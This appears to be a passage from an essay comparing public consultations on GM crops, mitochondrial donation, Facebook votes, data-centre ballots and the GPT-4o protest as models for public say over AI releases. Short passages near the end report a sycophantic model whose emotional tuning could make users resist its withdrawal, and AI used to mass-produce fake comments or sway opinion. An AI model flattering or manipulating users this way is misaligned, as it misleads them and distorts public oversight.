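The official report came out that September. More than half of the participants said farmers should never grow GM crops under any circumstances, according to a BBC story copied in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. The report's main conclusions included that people were generally uneasy, that there was little support for growing the crops soon, and that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the issue, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*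 (2003).

The evaluators checked these conclusions against a representative survey. The polling firm MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes, starting the day after the debate ended. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. In the official report, more than four in five people had been against GM crops, according to a news agency story in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The evaluators concluded that outright opposition was "probably lower" than many of the debate's findings indicated.

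### How volunteers can produce a lopsided result

The organisers received 36,553 feedback forms, 27 times the number of interviews MORI conducted. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the forms seem to have overstated opposition by more than 40 points. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the questions were worded.

Opponents did not have to be very unusual to produce such a gap. Suppose 36% of the population opposes GM crops, and opponents are *r* times as likely as everyone else to send in a form. For opponents to send 80% of the forms,

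$$\frac{0.36\,r}{0.36\,r + 0.64} = 0.8$$

which gives *r* ≈ 7. That sounds like a large difference, but hardly anyone filled in a form. Among Britain's roughly 47 million adults at the time, it would mean that about one opponent in 580 responded, compared with about one in 4,100 of everyone else. Someone who is angry about a subject could easily be seven times as likely to spend an evening on it as someone with no strong view.

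The trade body for GM companies attributed the result to campaign groups, which it claimed had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. We can't tell from the arithmetic who was right, but it shows that the result could have arisen without orchestration. Removing coordinated replies would therefore not have made the remaining forms representative.

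More surprisingly, the polls and the official report also differed on which way opinion was moving. In MORI polls that asked the same question each time, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate. The share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25% to 33% and then 39%. The official report found attitudes hardening among people who engaged with the subject, while the country as a whole seemed to be losing interest in taking sides. Part of the fall in opposition could be due to the questionnaire, because the last survey included many other questions about GM food, which may have reminded people of arguments on both sides.

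Both findings could be true. The recruited groups offered the best test of whether learning hardens attitudes, because their members answered the 13 questions at both their first and second meetings. But there were only 77 members and no control group, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points. In Meta's forums, participants became more positive about AI after deliberating. Learning about a technology evidently doesn't always shift opinion in the same direction, and supporters of a release have no more reason than its opponents to assume an informed public will agree with them.

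The survey also found the British wary of GM food, with 42% thinking its risks outweighed its benefits and 20% thinking the reverse. While 85% thought scientists didn't know enough about its long-term effects on health, 56% agreed that it could benefit people in developing countries, and 56% said they had mixed feelings. The forms and the survey both pointed to caution, but they differed on how many people would reject the crops whatever the evidence, which is what a minister deciding between a ban and strict conditions most needed to know.

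### What the government and the companies did

Beckett announced the government's decision in March 2004. She said the government would judge each crop separately rather than ban or approve all GM crops. It opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in the field trials, because the way farmers managed those crops was worse for wildlife than conventional farming. It agreed in principle to commercial growing of one GM maize, subject to conditions.

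The government decided on each crop according to its trial results. If it had treated the feedback forms as a vote, it would have rejected the maize as well. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the government had promised to take lay views into account alongside those of its expert advisers, and it may have kept that promise. But people who had answered "never" on the form could reasonably feel that nobody had listened.

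Three weeks later the maize's developer, Bayer CropScience, abandoned its plans to sell it in Britain, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. The withdrawal gave objectors more of what they wanted than the government had. Public hostility may have contributed by making politicians more inclined to impose strict conditions and supermarkets less inclined to sell GM products, but that hostility was already years old, and the debate was only one expression of it.

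### Mitochondrial donation

In 2012 the British government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation, a new treatment meant to stop mothers from passing on certain diseases. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. In the treatment, doctors move the nuclear DNA, which contains nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. A 1990 law prohibited clinics from offering this, so Parliament had to decide whether to allow it.

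The HFEA gathered opinions in five ways, described in the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013). The table combines the evaluation's account of who took part with published results.

| Method | Who took part | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in three cities, each meeting twice | About 90 recruited members of the public | Generally in favour, if the treatment was safe and regulated |
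| Representative survey | 979 people, interviewed face to face | 56% positive, 10% negative, about a third undecided or unsure |
| Two open meetings | 92 people who chose to come | Mixed, with strong support at one of them |
| Patient focus group and a telephone interview | 7 people affected by mitochondrial disease | "Extremely positive", though some wanted the risks explained better |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 people and organisations who chose to reply | More opposed than in favour |

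The survey figures and the patients' verdict come from HuffPost UK's *Three-Parent Babies*. Humphris-Bach (2015) adds in *Public dialogue* that people's support depended largely on safety and success rates, and that their main stated reason was that parents could have healthy children who were genetically their own.

The level of opposition to the treatment in the open questionnaire depends on which replies are counted. Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, quote the HFEA's annex. Of 1,235 answers to the main question, 349 accepted both versions of the technique, 106 agreed with caveats and 502 rejected them. That is 41% against and 37% in favour, which fits the official description of "slightly more" opposition. Another 503 people sent letters or emails that didn't follow the questionnaire, and about 300 of them opposed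 the treatment. Including them raises the opposition to about 46%.

Cussins and Shanks, who wrote for a campaign group that opposes inheritable genetic changes, say this shows that a majority rejected the treatment. Opponents had a clear lead but fell slightly short of a majority. Cussins and Shanks also accuse the HFEA of misrepresenting its data when it announced "broad public support". This assumes that the largest group of respondents should carry the most weight, and the GM forms show why it shouldn't.

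SPUC's *Please respond urgently to consultation on mitochondrial disease*, an appeal from an anti-abortion group, offered supporters a briefing with simple points to make. Of the 1,260 people who replied through the website, 57 had a mitochondrial disease and 151 were relatives or friends of someone who did. Patients and their families were therefore greatly overrepresented, but people with strong ethical objections seem to have been more numerous still. The replies mainly reflected the balance between these two motivated groups, with very little input from the rest of the public.

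Watermeyer and Rowe instead argue that a questionnaire produces quick reactions, while people in workshops have time to ask questions and think. This can't fully explain the difference, because the 979 survey respondents had no discussion either and were clearly favourable. The organisers chose the participants for both the survey and the workshops, but not for the open questionnaire, so recruitment probably explains more of the difference than deliberation does.

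### From the consultation to the 2015 law

The HFEA sent its advice to ministers in March 2013. In July the government said it largely accepted the advice and would draft regulations, while acknowledging that many respondents had significant ethical reservations (Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013)). A second consultation followed, on the text of the regulations. The House of Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 on February 3, 2015 (UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015)). Three weeks later the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to block them (UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015)).

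Humphris-Bach calls the public's views "crucial" to the change in the law. She had a stake in that view, because she worked for Sciencewise, the government programme that helped pay for the consultation. Patients and eminent scientists also campaigned for the treatment, and members of Parliament could vote with their consciences. But the consultation can be linked to the law. England's chief medical officer cited its conclusion when announcing the government's decision, and the conditions participants attached, safety and regulation, became central to the system Parliament approved.

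### Questions that tilt the answer

The HFEA's survey asked first about medical research in general, then about fertility treatment and embryo testing, and only then about mitochondrial disease. Cussins and Shanks call this order a classic way to get the result a pollster wants. Watermeyer and Rowe found most of the questions neutral and balanced, and some explanation was necessary because few people know what mitochondria are. But the 56% figure, the survey's most-quoted result, comes from a question about "altering the genetic make-up of an egg or embryo" to remove the chance of disease. The interviewer didn't mention the treatment's most controversial feature, genetic material from a third person, until the next question.

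In 2014 CARE, a Christian charity, had the polling firm ComRes ask 2,031 people whether the law should permit "3-parent embryos", which CARE opposed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Majority of UK Women Oppose Legalizing the Creation of "3-Person Embryos"* reports that 35% were for, 34% were against and 31% didn't know. After the pollster told respondents that some scientists had safety concerns, 41% said they were less likely to support the change. The HFEA had presented the same procedure as a way to prevent a disease, while CARE presented it as the creation of an unusual kind of embryo. The surveys were more than a year apart and used different methods, so wording may not account for the whole difference, but neither result alone would be a safe basis for a law.

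The available answers also mattered. The survey's last question was who should decide about individual couples if Parliament changed the law, and the options were expert regulators, medical specialists or the couple themselves. As Watermeyer and Rowe point out, nobody could answer that the law shouldn't change. The open questionnaire had a similar question that included this answer, and 551 of 1,143 people chose it. An AI company could make the same mistake by asking the public whether a new model should go first to hospitals, researchers or paying customers, without letting them answer that it shouldn't be released.

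Even workshops are vulnerable to this. According to Cussins and Shanks, the organisers dropped a study from the discussion material after it had worried earlier participants, saying it was only marginally relevant. Dropping it may have been sensible. But the HFEA's report described some participants' trust in the treatment's safety as "relatively fragile, and easily disrupted by new information". When support is so sensitive to one study, organisers should have to publish what they leave out.

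### Consulting before the evidence is in

"GM Nation?" ended on July 18, 2003, before the results of the government's crop trials were available. In June, the New Statesman (2003) wrote that people widely expected the trials to favour GM crops. The results came out in October and were unfavourable for two of the three kinds of crop. Participants therefore lacked the evidence on which the government later based its decision when they debated whether farmers should grow these crops. The government had also commissioned reviews of the science and the economics, but it published them in July, too late to be of much use to most of the meetings.

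Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that members of the commission that had proposed the GM debate called the initial £250,000 budget "derisory", objected to the timetable and warned that the exercise could look like public relations. Haste and money were still among the complaints when the evaluation appeared, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). One result was an official video that, by the Open University's account, most people found uninspiring and ignored.

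The HFEA also consulted people before scientists had established that mitochondrial donation was safe, but it handled the uncertainty better. When its interviewers explained that the changes would pass to future generations, they asked for people's reactions "assuming that scientists could show that this is safe". This separated the question of values from the question of safety, so the public could say whether it accepted the treatment in principle while specialists took as long as they needed to examine the risks. Even after Parliament changed the law, the HFEA told clinics to wait for another expert review before applying for permission.

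A conditional question like this would suit AI releases because an organiser can ask it before the model exists. People could say whether they would accept a model that finds software flaws if tests showed that its safeguards stopped almost all misuse. But the condition has to be specific. "Assuming it is safe" was tolerable for a treatment because a regulator would later examine it in detail. If the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is safe, people who answer on that assumption leave the main point in dispute to the company.

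### Whether anyone had to respond

People also need a reason to believe that their answers will matter. Watermeyer and Rowe noticed some apathy at the HFEA's workshop in Cardiff, where participants doubted that the consultation would affect policy. However, the HFEA had to advise ministers, who would then have to put regulations before Parliament to allow the treatment, so somebody had to take a public position at each step. The HFEA, ministers and Parliament didn't have to do what the participants wanted, but they couldn't easily ignore the consultation.

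Beckett's promise to listen was vaguer. One of the indicators of success chosen by the organisers of "GM Nation?" was whether their report "could reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government". That is almost impossible to check when nobody has said beforehand how ministers will weigh the public's views against scientific evidence. If the government had planned to judge each crop by its effects on wildlife, it could have said so before the debate, and participants could have discussed whether that was the right test. Many objectors cared about other things, such as large companies' control of farming, which no field trial could measure.

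The survey after the debate suggests that the debate made more people want a say in decisions about GM food but did not increase their trust in regulators. The share of respondents who wanted to be consulted personally rose from 27% in 2002 to 45% in 2003, and the share who thought the general public should be involved rose from 71% to 81%. Only 296 people answered these questions in 2002, but an increase of 18 points is too large to be sampling error. Confidence that the government regulated GM food adequately hardly changed, at 20% in 2002 and 19% in 2003.

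### Where the comparison with AI fails

Mitochondrial donation became legal in the UK 29 months after the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority opened its consultation, and the final safety review took almost two more years. If a consultation on an AI model took that long, the company would have replaced the model several times before it finished. The question about GM crops stayed much the same from 2001 to 2004, so people's answers were still relevant when the government made its decision. In AI, only questions about whole classes of models are likely to stay relevant that long.

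Evidence about the earlier technologies was also much easier to obtain. The Royal Society published the results of the crop trials, and the HFEA publishes its licensing decisions. Opponents of both technologies could read the same studies as officials and hire their own scientists to criticise them. The most important tests of a frontier model may be confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help somebody make one. A Danish panel could summon an expert who disagreed with the government, but an AI panel might find that everyone who had seen the test results worked for the company or had promised to keep them secret.

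British law prohibited mitochondrial donation until Parliament allowed it, and GM crops could not go on sale without official consent, so the inventors had to wait while the public debated. In most countries, an AI company can release a model unless someone stops it, so there is no obvious time for a public debate to start, and no decision-maker has to wait for it to end. The American government can intervene, but it did so in June 2026 without a public debate. The earlier cases are therefore much more useful for learning how to advise a public authority that can refuse approval than how to advise a company.

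Neither of the British technologies was fully reversible. Pollen from GM crops can spread to other fields, and a girl born after mitochondrial donation can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. But the regulator of mitochondrial donation, the HFEA, could limit how quickly the treatment spread and stop it if the first results were bad. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, after reviewing each case individually, and eight babies had been born (HFEA, 2025). A company that publishes a model's weights could reach more people than that within a minute, and nobody could study the first few cases before deciding whether to allow the rest.

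## Votes, public comments and user protest

The British consultations on GM crops and mitochondrial donation began because the government wanted to know what people thought. People have also tried to influence decisions about technology by voting, sending comments and complaining, sometimes without being asked. Most of these efforts were about privacy rules, buildings or national AI strategies. The two closest to release decisions were an American consultation on open-weight models and a protest that led OpenAI to bring back a model it had withdrawn.

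### Facebook's votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its terms and privacy policy. According to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), the company had to hold a vote on any proposal that drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, and it promised to obey the result if more than 30% of active users took part. Otherwise, the vote was only advisory.

This was a stronger formal role than OpenAI or Anthropic has offered the public. A vote that starts automatically and binds the company would be close to Level 4 of the Democracy Levels, but turnout never came near the threshold.

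| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 253.5 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | About 300 million |

The 2009 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) and ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, and those for June 2012 from Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*. Slightly more people voted in December 2012 than in 2009, but Facebook had grown so much that a binding result needed five times as many votes. By then, users could easily force a vote with 7,000 comments, or about 7 for every million users, but they had practically no chance of making the result binding, which took 300,000 votes for every million.

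The threshold also meant that not voting helped the company's proposal, which gave its supporters a reason not to vote. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 290 want to reject a change and 20 want to accept it. If they all vote, turnout is 31% and the rejection is binding. If the 20 supporters don't vote, turnout falls to 29% and the company can go ahead.

Facebook did not apply the rule consistently. In 2009, about 75% of voters chose Facebook's proposed new terms, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the company would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid. In December 2012, 88% of voters chose to keep the existing policies and reject changes that included the abolition of voting. Writing for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) said that the result was advisory because fewer than 1% of users had taken part, despite emails and notices in their news feeds.

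Low turnout was a fair reason to doubt the result. The voters were self-selected, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had urged users to vote no. Voters also had to accept or reject several changes at once, including sharing data with Instagram, so the result doesn't show how many of them cared about keeping the vote. But the 2009 turnout was no better evidence of support, and Facebook accepted that result. Facebook said it ended the votes because the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). That is a reasonable complaint about the 7,000-comment trigger, but Facebook could have fixed the trigger and kept the vote.

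Researchers quoted by ITPro called Facebook's first user vote "democracy theatre", and the later votes gave little reason to disagree. An AI company that let its users vote on its next model under Facebook's rule would almost certainly never have to follow the result.

### Local votes on data centres

American voters had much more power over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local measures in 10 states, by a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review of industrial projects. (Other counts are higher, perhaps because they include votes from earlier in the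 year.)

Many of these votes had direct legal or political effects. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), Port Washington, Wisconsin, had voted earlier in the year, with 66% in favour, to require voter approval for any special tax district worth over $10 million. Cities use such districts to finance data centres, among other projects.

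The score of 40 to 1 makes opinion look more one-sided than it was. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. The votes therefore probably took place where opponents were already well organised. Mahoney puts the share of voters who rejected data centres at 77%. If most towns were near that average, the industry would lose almost everywhere, even with nearly a quarter of voters on its side. Still, 77% is a large majority, close to the 76% in an NBC exit poll who said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

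A network of groups linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on the elections, but Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, writes that it gained little. Much of the money went to candidates rather than local measures, so the result is only weak evidence that companies can't win a local vote by spending money.

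### Whether the ballots were about AI

Residents of some towns can vote on data centres, and they might be using those votes to object to AI itself because they have no vote on whether OpenAI releases a model. *Less Popular Than Coal* (Recht, 2026) interprets the results of these votes this way, calling data centres "a big, ugly, legible signal of a deeply unpopular industry".

Most opponents of local AI data centers give reasons other than concerns about AI. In Gallup polling described in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Fewer mentioned concerns about AI.

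The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) offers a better test, because people don't always know or admit their reasons. Between the spring and the summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, but the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country did not grow. If dislike of AI were behind the opposition, people who liked AI should also have minded data centres less. They did not:

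| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect harm from AI, but nearly as likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found some support for both interpretations. Its researchers gave 3,200 adults a list of five factors, including AI development, and nearly 80% said all five had influenced their view. In their own words, however, opponents mostly wrote about water, resources and the environment. The researchers also asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would win them over. The median answer to this hypothetical question was $10,000, which makes more sense as compensation for noise and higher bills than for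 a risk to humanity. But 22% wanted more than $1 million, and some of them may have had an objection that no payment could meet.

Davies (2026), in *they paved paradise and put up a data centre*, thinks people are instead angry about being ignored, which these surveys don't rule out. In his account, AI companies tell the public that the technology is coming whatever people think, and often begin their dealings with local representatives by asking them to sign a secrecy agreement. He sees data centres as the "attackable surface" of a system that offends people. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could be as angry about being ignored as someone who never does, which would fit the Annenberg figures.

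A survey experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the same building to every respondent but randomly vary whether it would run AI models or store bank records, and whether the developer had consulted residents before choosing the site. For now, it is safest to treat the ballots as votes on data centres. They show that people will use a binding say when they have one, but not how people would use a say over models.

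Votes to block data centres would be a clumsy way to control model releases. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Restrictions on that scale could slow the whole industry. Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) argues that opponents will need to go further than local votes. But a town that blocks a data centre can't choose which models it affects, because a model that helps doctors and one that helps criminals could run in the same building.

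### Governments' requests for comment on AI

Governments have also asked the public for written comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American consultation, held in early 2024, is the most relevant to release because it was about open-weight models. The other two were about responsible AI and a national plan for adopting AI.

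| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 days |
| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36%) | Academics (58%) |
| Share from firms | 9% | 24% | 25% |

There was about one response for every million Americans and one for every 50,000 Australians. (The Australian percentages cover the 447 responses that the government published, and the Colombian share for firms covers the whole private sector.) Aaronson and Moreno blame the low response on poor publicity and unhelpful material. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. In Colombia, at least one respondent had trouble finding the draft plan, and only one of the 73 responses came from someone classed simply as an individual.

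Australia did more to reach people, with a virtual town hall for 345 participants and a series of roundtables. Its consultation may also have benefited from the scandal over Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from welfare recipients. A royal commission published its report on the scheme during the consultation, which gave Australians a concrete reason to care about government algorithms.

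Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments changed its policy in response to the comments. The evidence is strongest for Colombia, which published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the plan did not identify any changes. The American agency's report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report.

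That verdict seems a little harsh on Australia. Its government published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. The response addressed points from an anonymous individual as well as from large organisations. This did not let the public decide, but people could at least see what had happened to their comments. It is also hard to prove that comments had no influence, because a government that already agreed with them would have had nothing to change.

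People chose whether to respond, as they did with the open questionnaires on GM crops and mitochondrial donation, so the responses can't show what the public wanted. In the American consultation, for example, 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous, and Aaronson and Moreno say these people strongly favoured open-source AI.

### Fake comments

A consultation with millions of responses can be even less informative. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them more for faster access to consumers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

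The broadband industry paid for a $4.2 million campaign in favour of repeal. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of those firms made up the responses, according to the attorney general's report as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

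There were fake comments on the other side as well. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, a college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million. That was almost as many as a multimillion-dollar campaign produced. Around 4 million comments were probably genuine, but the total was misleading because most of the comments were fake.

The attorney general found that many of the fake comments had provided "cover" for the repeal. The commission may well have repealed the rules without them, but they made the decision look more popular than it was. A company that wanted a permissive rule on model releases would have the same incentive to fake public support, and faking it is easier now that AI models can write millions of comments that share no sentences. Officials can't rely on copied text to find those fakes.

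Fake comments do the most damage when officials count them. If officials read comments for their arguments, repeating a bad argument a million times adds nothing, and a good argument is useful whoever wrote it. An agency that consults on model releases should therefore avoid announcing how many people were for or against. If it wants to know how many people agree, it can survey a random sample, which is much harder to flood because the organisers choose whom to ask.

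### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) attributes the reversal to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay for ChatGPT. They said they needed more time to move some of their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over the chatbot's tone.

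GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its newer models now had the improvements and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised notice before any future removal, and users got 15 days.

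The protest was partly about the way OpenAI made its decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the movement, sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. It classed 15% as about people's experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% as about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Other posts discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. A company could deal with many of these procedural complaints by setting a minimum notice period in advance.

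### Whether attachment shows the public interest

Heavy users know things about a model that its developer may not. OpenAI could measure how often people used GPT-4o, but it could not easily measure what a particular person would lose without it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users described the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. Even if OpenAI was right to retire it, their distress was a real harm of the decision, and the protest was an effective way to bring it to the company's attention.

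The protest is much weaker evidence that keeping the model was in the public interest. Critics had described one version of GPT-4o as nearly sycophantic. A model that flatters people may win their loyalty while giving them bad advice, so the users most attached to it are not necessarily the ones it has helped most. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. If a company found that such a model was harming some of its users, those same users might protest most strongly against its withdrawal.

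Users' attachment to a model does not make their preferences worthless. People also become attached to pubs and football clubs, and few would say this disqualifies them from objecting when one closes. But unlike a pub or club, a model adapts its responses to each user, thousands of times a day.

The protesters were also a small and unusual part of the public. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed all 1,482 distinct English-language posts on X that used the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. More people must have complained elsewhere, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a great many people. People harmed by GPT-4o, or by someone else's use of it, had little reason to join a campaign to keep it.

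### Who took part and who had to answer

The number of people who took part had little to do with whether they got their way.

| Channel | Who took part | Main risk of capture | Did anyone have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's votes | Users who chose to vote | The company wrote the rules and could abolish them | Only if turnout passed 30% |
| Data-centre ballots | Local voters | Campaign spending | Yes, where the measure was binding |
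| Comments on AI policy | Mostly individuals, academics and firms with an interest in AI | Fake or organised comments | No, though Australia did so in part |
| GPT-4o protest | Mainly attached users, many of them paying | The product can shape its users' preferences | No, but customers could leave |

Facebook ignored 589,141 votes against its proposal, while OpenAI agreed within a day to restore GPT-4o after protests from a much smaller group. Facebook's users paid nothing, and few were likely to leave over a privacy policy. OpenAI's protesters were paying customers who could cancel, and their request was easy to grant because the model already existed. They would probably have had less success asking OpenAI to delay GPT-5, a much larger concession. Protests failed to save GPT-4o in February 2026, when few people still used it.

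Residents of Piqua removed the officials who had supported Meta's data centre, and they did not have to be Meta's customers to do it. They had power because the law let them remove officials and because Meta needed something their city controlled. People who might be harmed by a model's release usually have neither advantage. They may have no subscription to cancel, and the developer doesn't need their permission.

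## Proposals for a public role in release decisions

Several recent proposals would give people some power over AI even if they aren't customers and own nothing a developer needs. Most concern how fast AI should advance or how models should behave, so they would need changes before they could be used to decide whether to release a particular model.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What triggers it | What it decides | Does it bind? |
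|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence until the public accepts it | The public, by an unspecified method | A wish to lift the ban | Whether development may go ahead | Yes, if governments adopt the ban |
| Global assembly as a witness | A citizens' assembly independent of labs and governments | A shared slowdown | The pace of frontier AI | It relies on trust, not coercion |
| Three-tier consultation | AI users, then discussion groups and assemblies | Companies and public bodies agree to hold it | What AI is for and what it must never do | No |
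| Constitution council | 100 Americans chosen by lot | A two-year cycle, or a change in AI capabilities | Which constitutions qualify a model for federal contracts | Only companies that want the contracts |
| Assemblies before and after emergencies | Members of a citizens' assembly | A date set in advance, then a review | Acceptable risks, and whether institutions kept to them | Depends on the law behind it |
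| Public reports of harm | People affected by a released model | Many similar reports | Whether to investigate or withdraw the model | Depends on who runs the system |

### A ban until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and until it has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

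A ban that could be lifted only with public support would give the public more power than any of the other proposals. The public could keep the ban in place even if every scientist thought a system was safe. But the ban covers development, so it would apply long before a company had a model to release.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, debated the statement with the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition might cover systems people want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics without endangering anyone. He also said that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so governments would have to exempt some approved group from the ban, giving that group a dangerous monopoly.

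Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence, and could instead require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system meets safety standards, as drug companies do. This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but it leaves out the half of the statement that gives the public a say.

Other critics object to the whole idea. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the ban futile and potentially dangerous. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Mitochondrial donation in Britain arguably met them, since it passed expert safety reviews and most people in a representative survey viewed it positively. Cars and television probably never faced such a test,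 so their history can't show whether they would have passed.

### How to measure public buy-in

The statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, or whose support it means, so a government could count everyone who didn't object as a supporter. The institute seems to have done the reverse with its own poll, counting everyone who didn't support a race to superintelligence as an opponent. Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't want such a race. In the poll, 5% supported fast, unregulated development and 73% wanted heavy regulation, so his 95% seems to include about 22% who chose neither.

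A law would therefore have to fix the question, the population and the required level of support in advance. It would also have to limit how often the government could ask. Suppose the law lifts the ban once 60% of people in a random survey of 2,000 agree, and true support is steady at 58%. A single survey has only about a 3.7% chance of reaching 60% by luck. If the government repeats it every month for two years, however, the chance that at least one survey reaches 60% is

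$$1-(1-0.037)^{24} \approx 0.60$$

One lucky survey result could then lift a ban that might be impossible to restore once somebody has built the system. Requiring three successful surveys in a row would cut the chance of this mistake to roughly 1 in 1,000. If true support were 62%, the first three surveys would all still succeed about 91% of the time.

Better statistics would not show whether public support should carry weight. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people may come to depend on AI, or that companies may promise them benefits that have yet to appear. Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Mowshowitz, remembers hearing at OpenAI, "We need to sell the public on AGI", meaning AI with general human-level abilities. A company with that aim could use its own chatbot to persuade people. In the experiment on economic policy, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.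 A deliberative poll, in which people also heard from opponents, would test public support better than an ordinary survey.

Public support would also have to last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. Many early survey respondents would be dead by the time scientists were satisfied, so survey results would need to expire after a set period.

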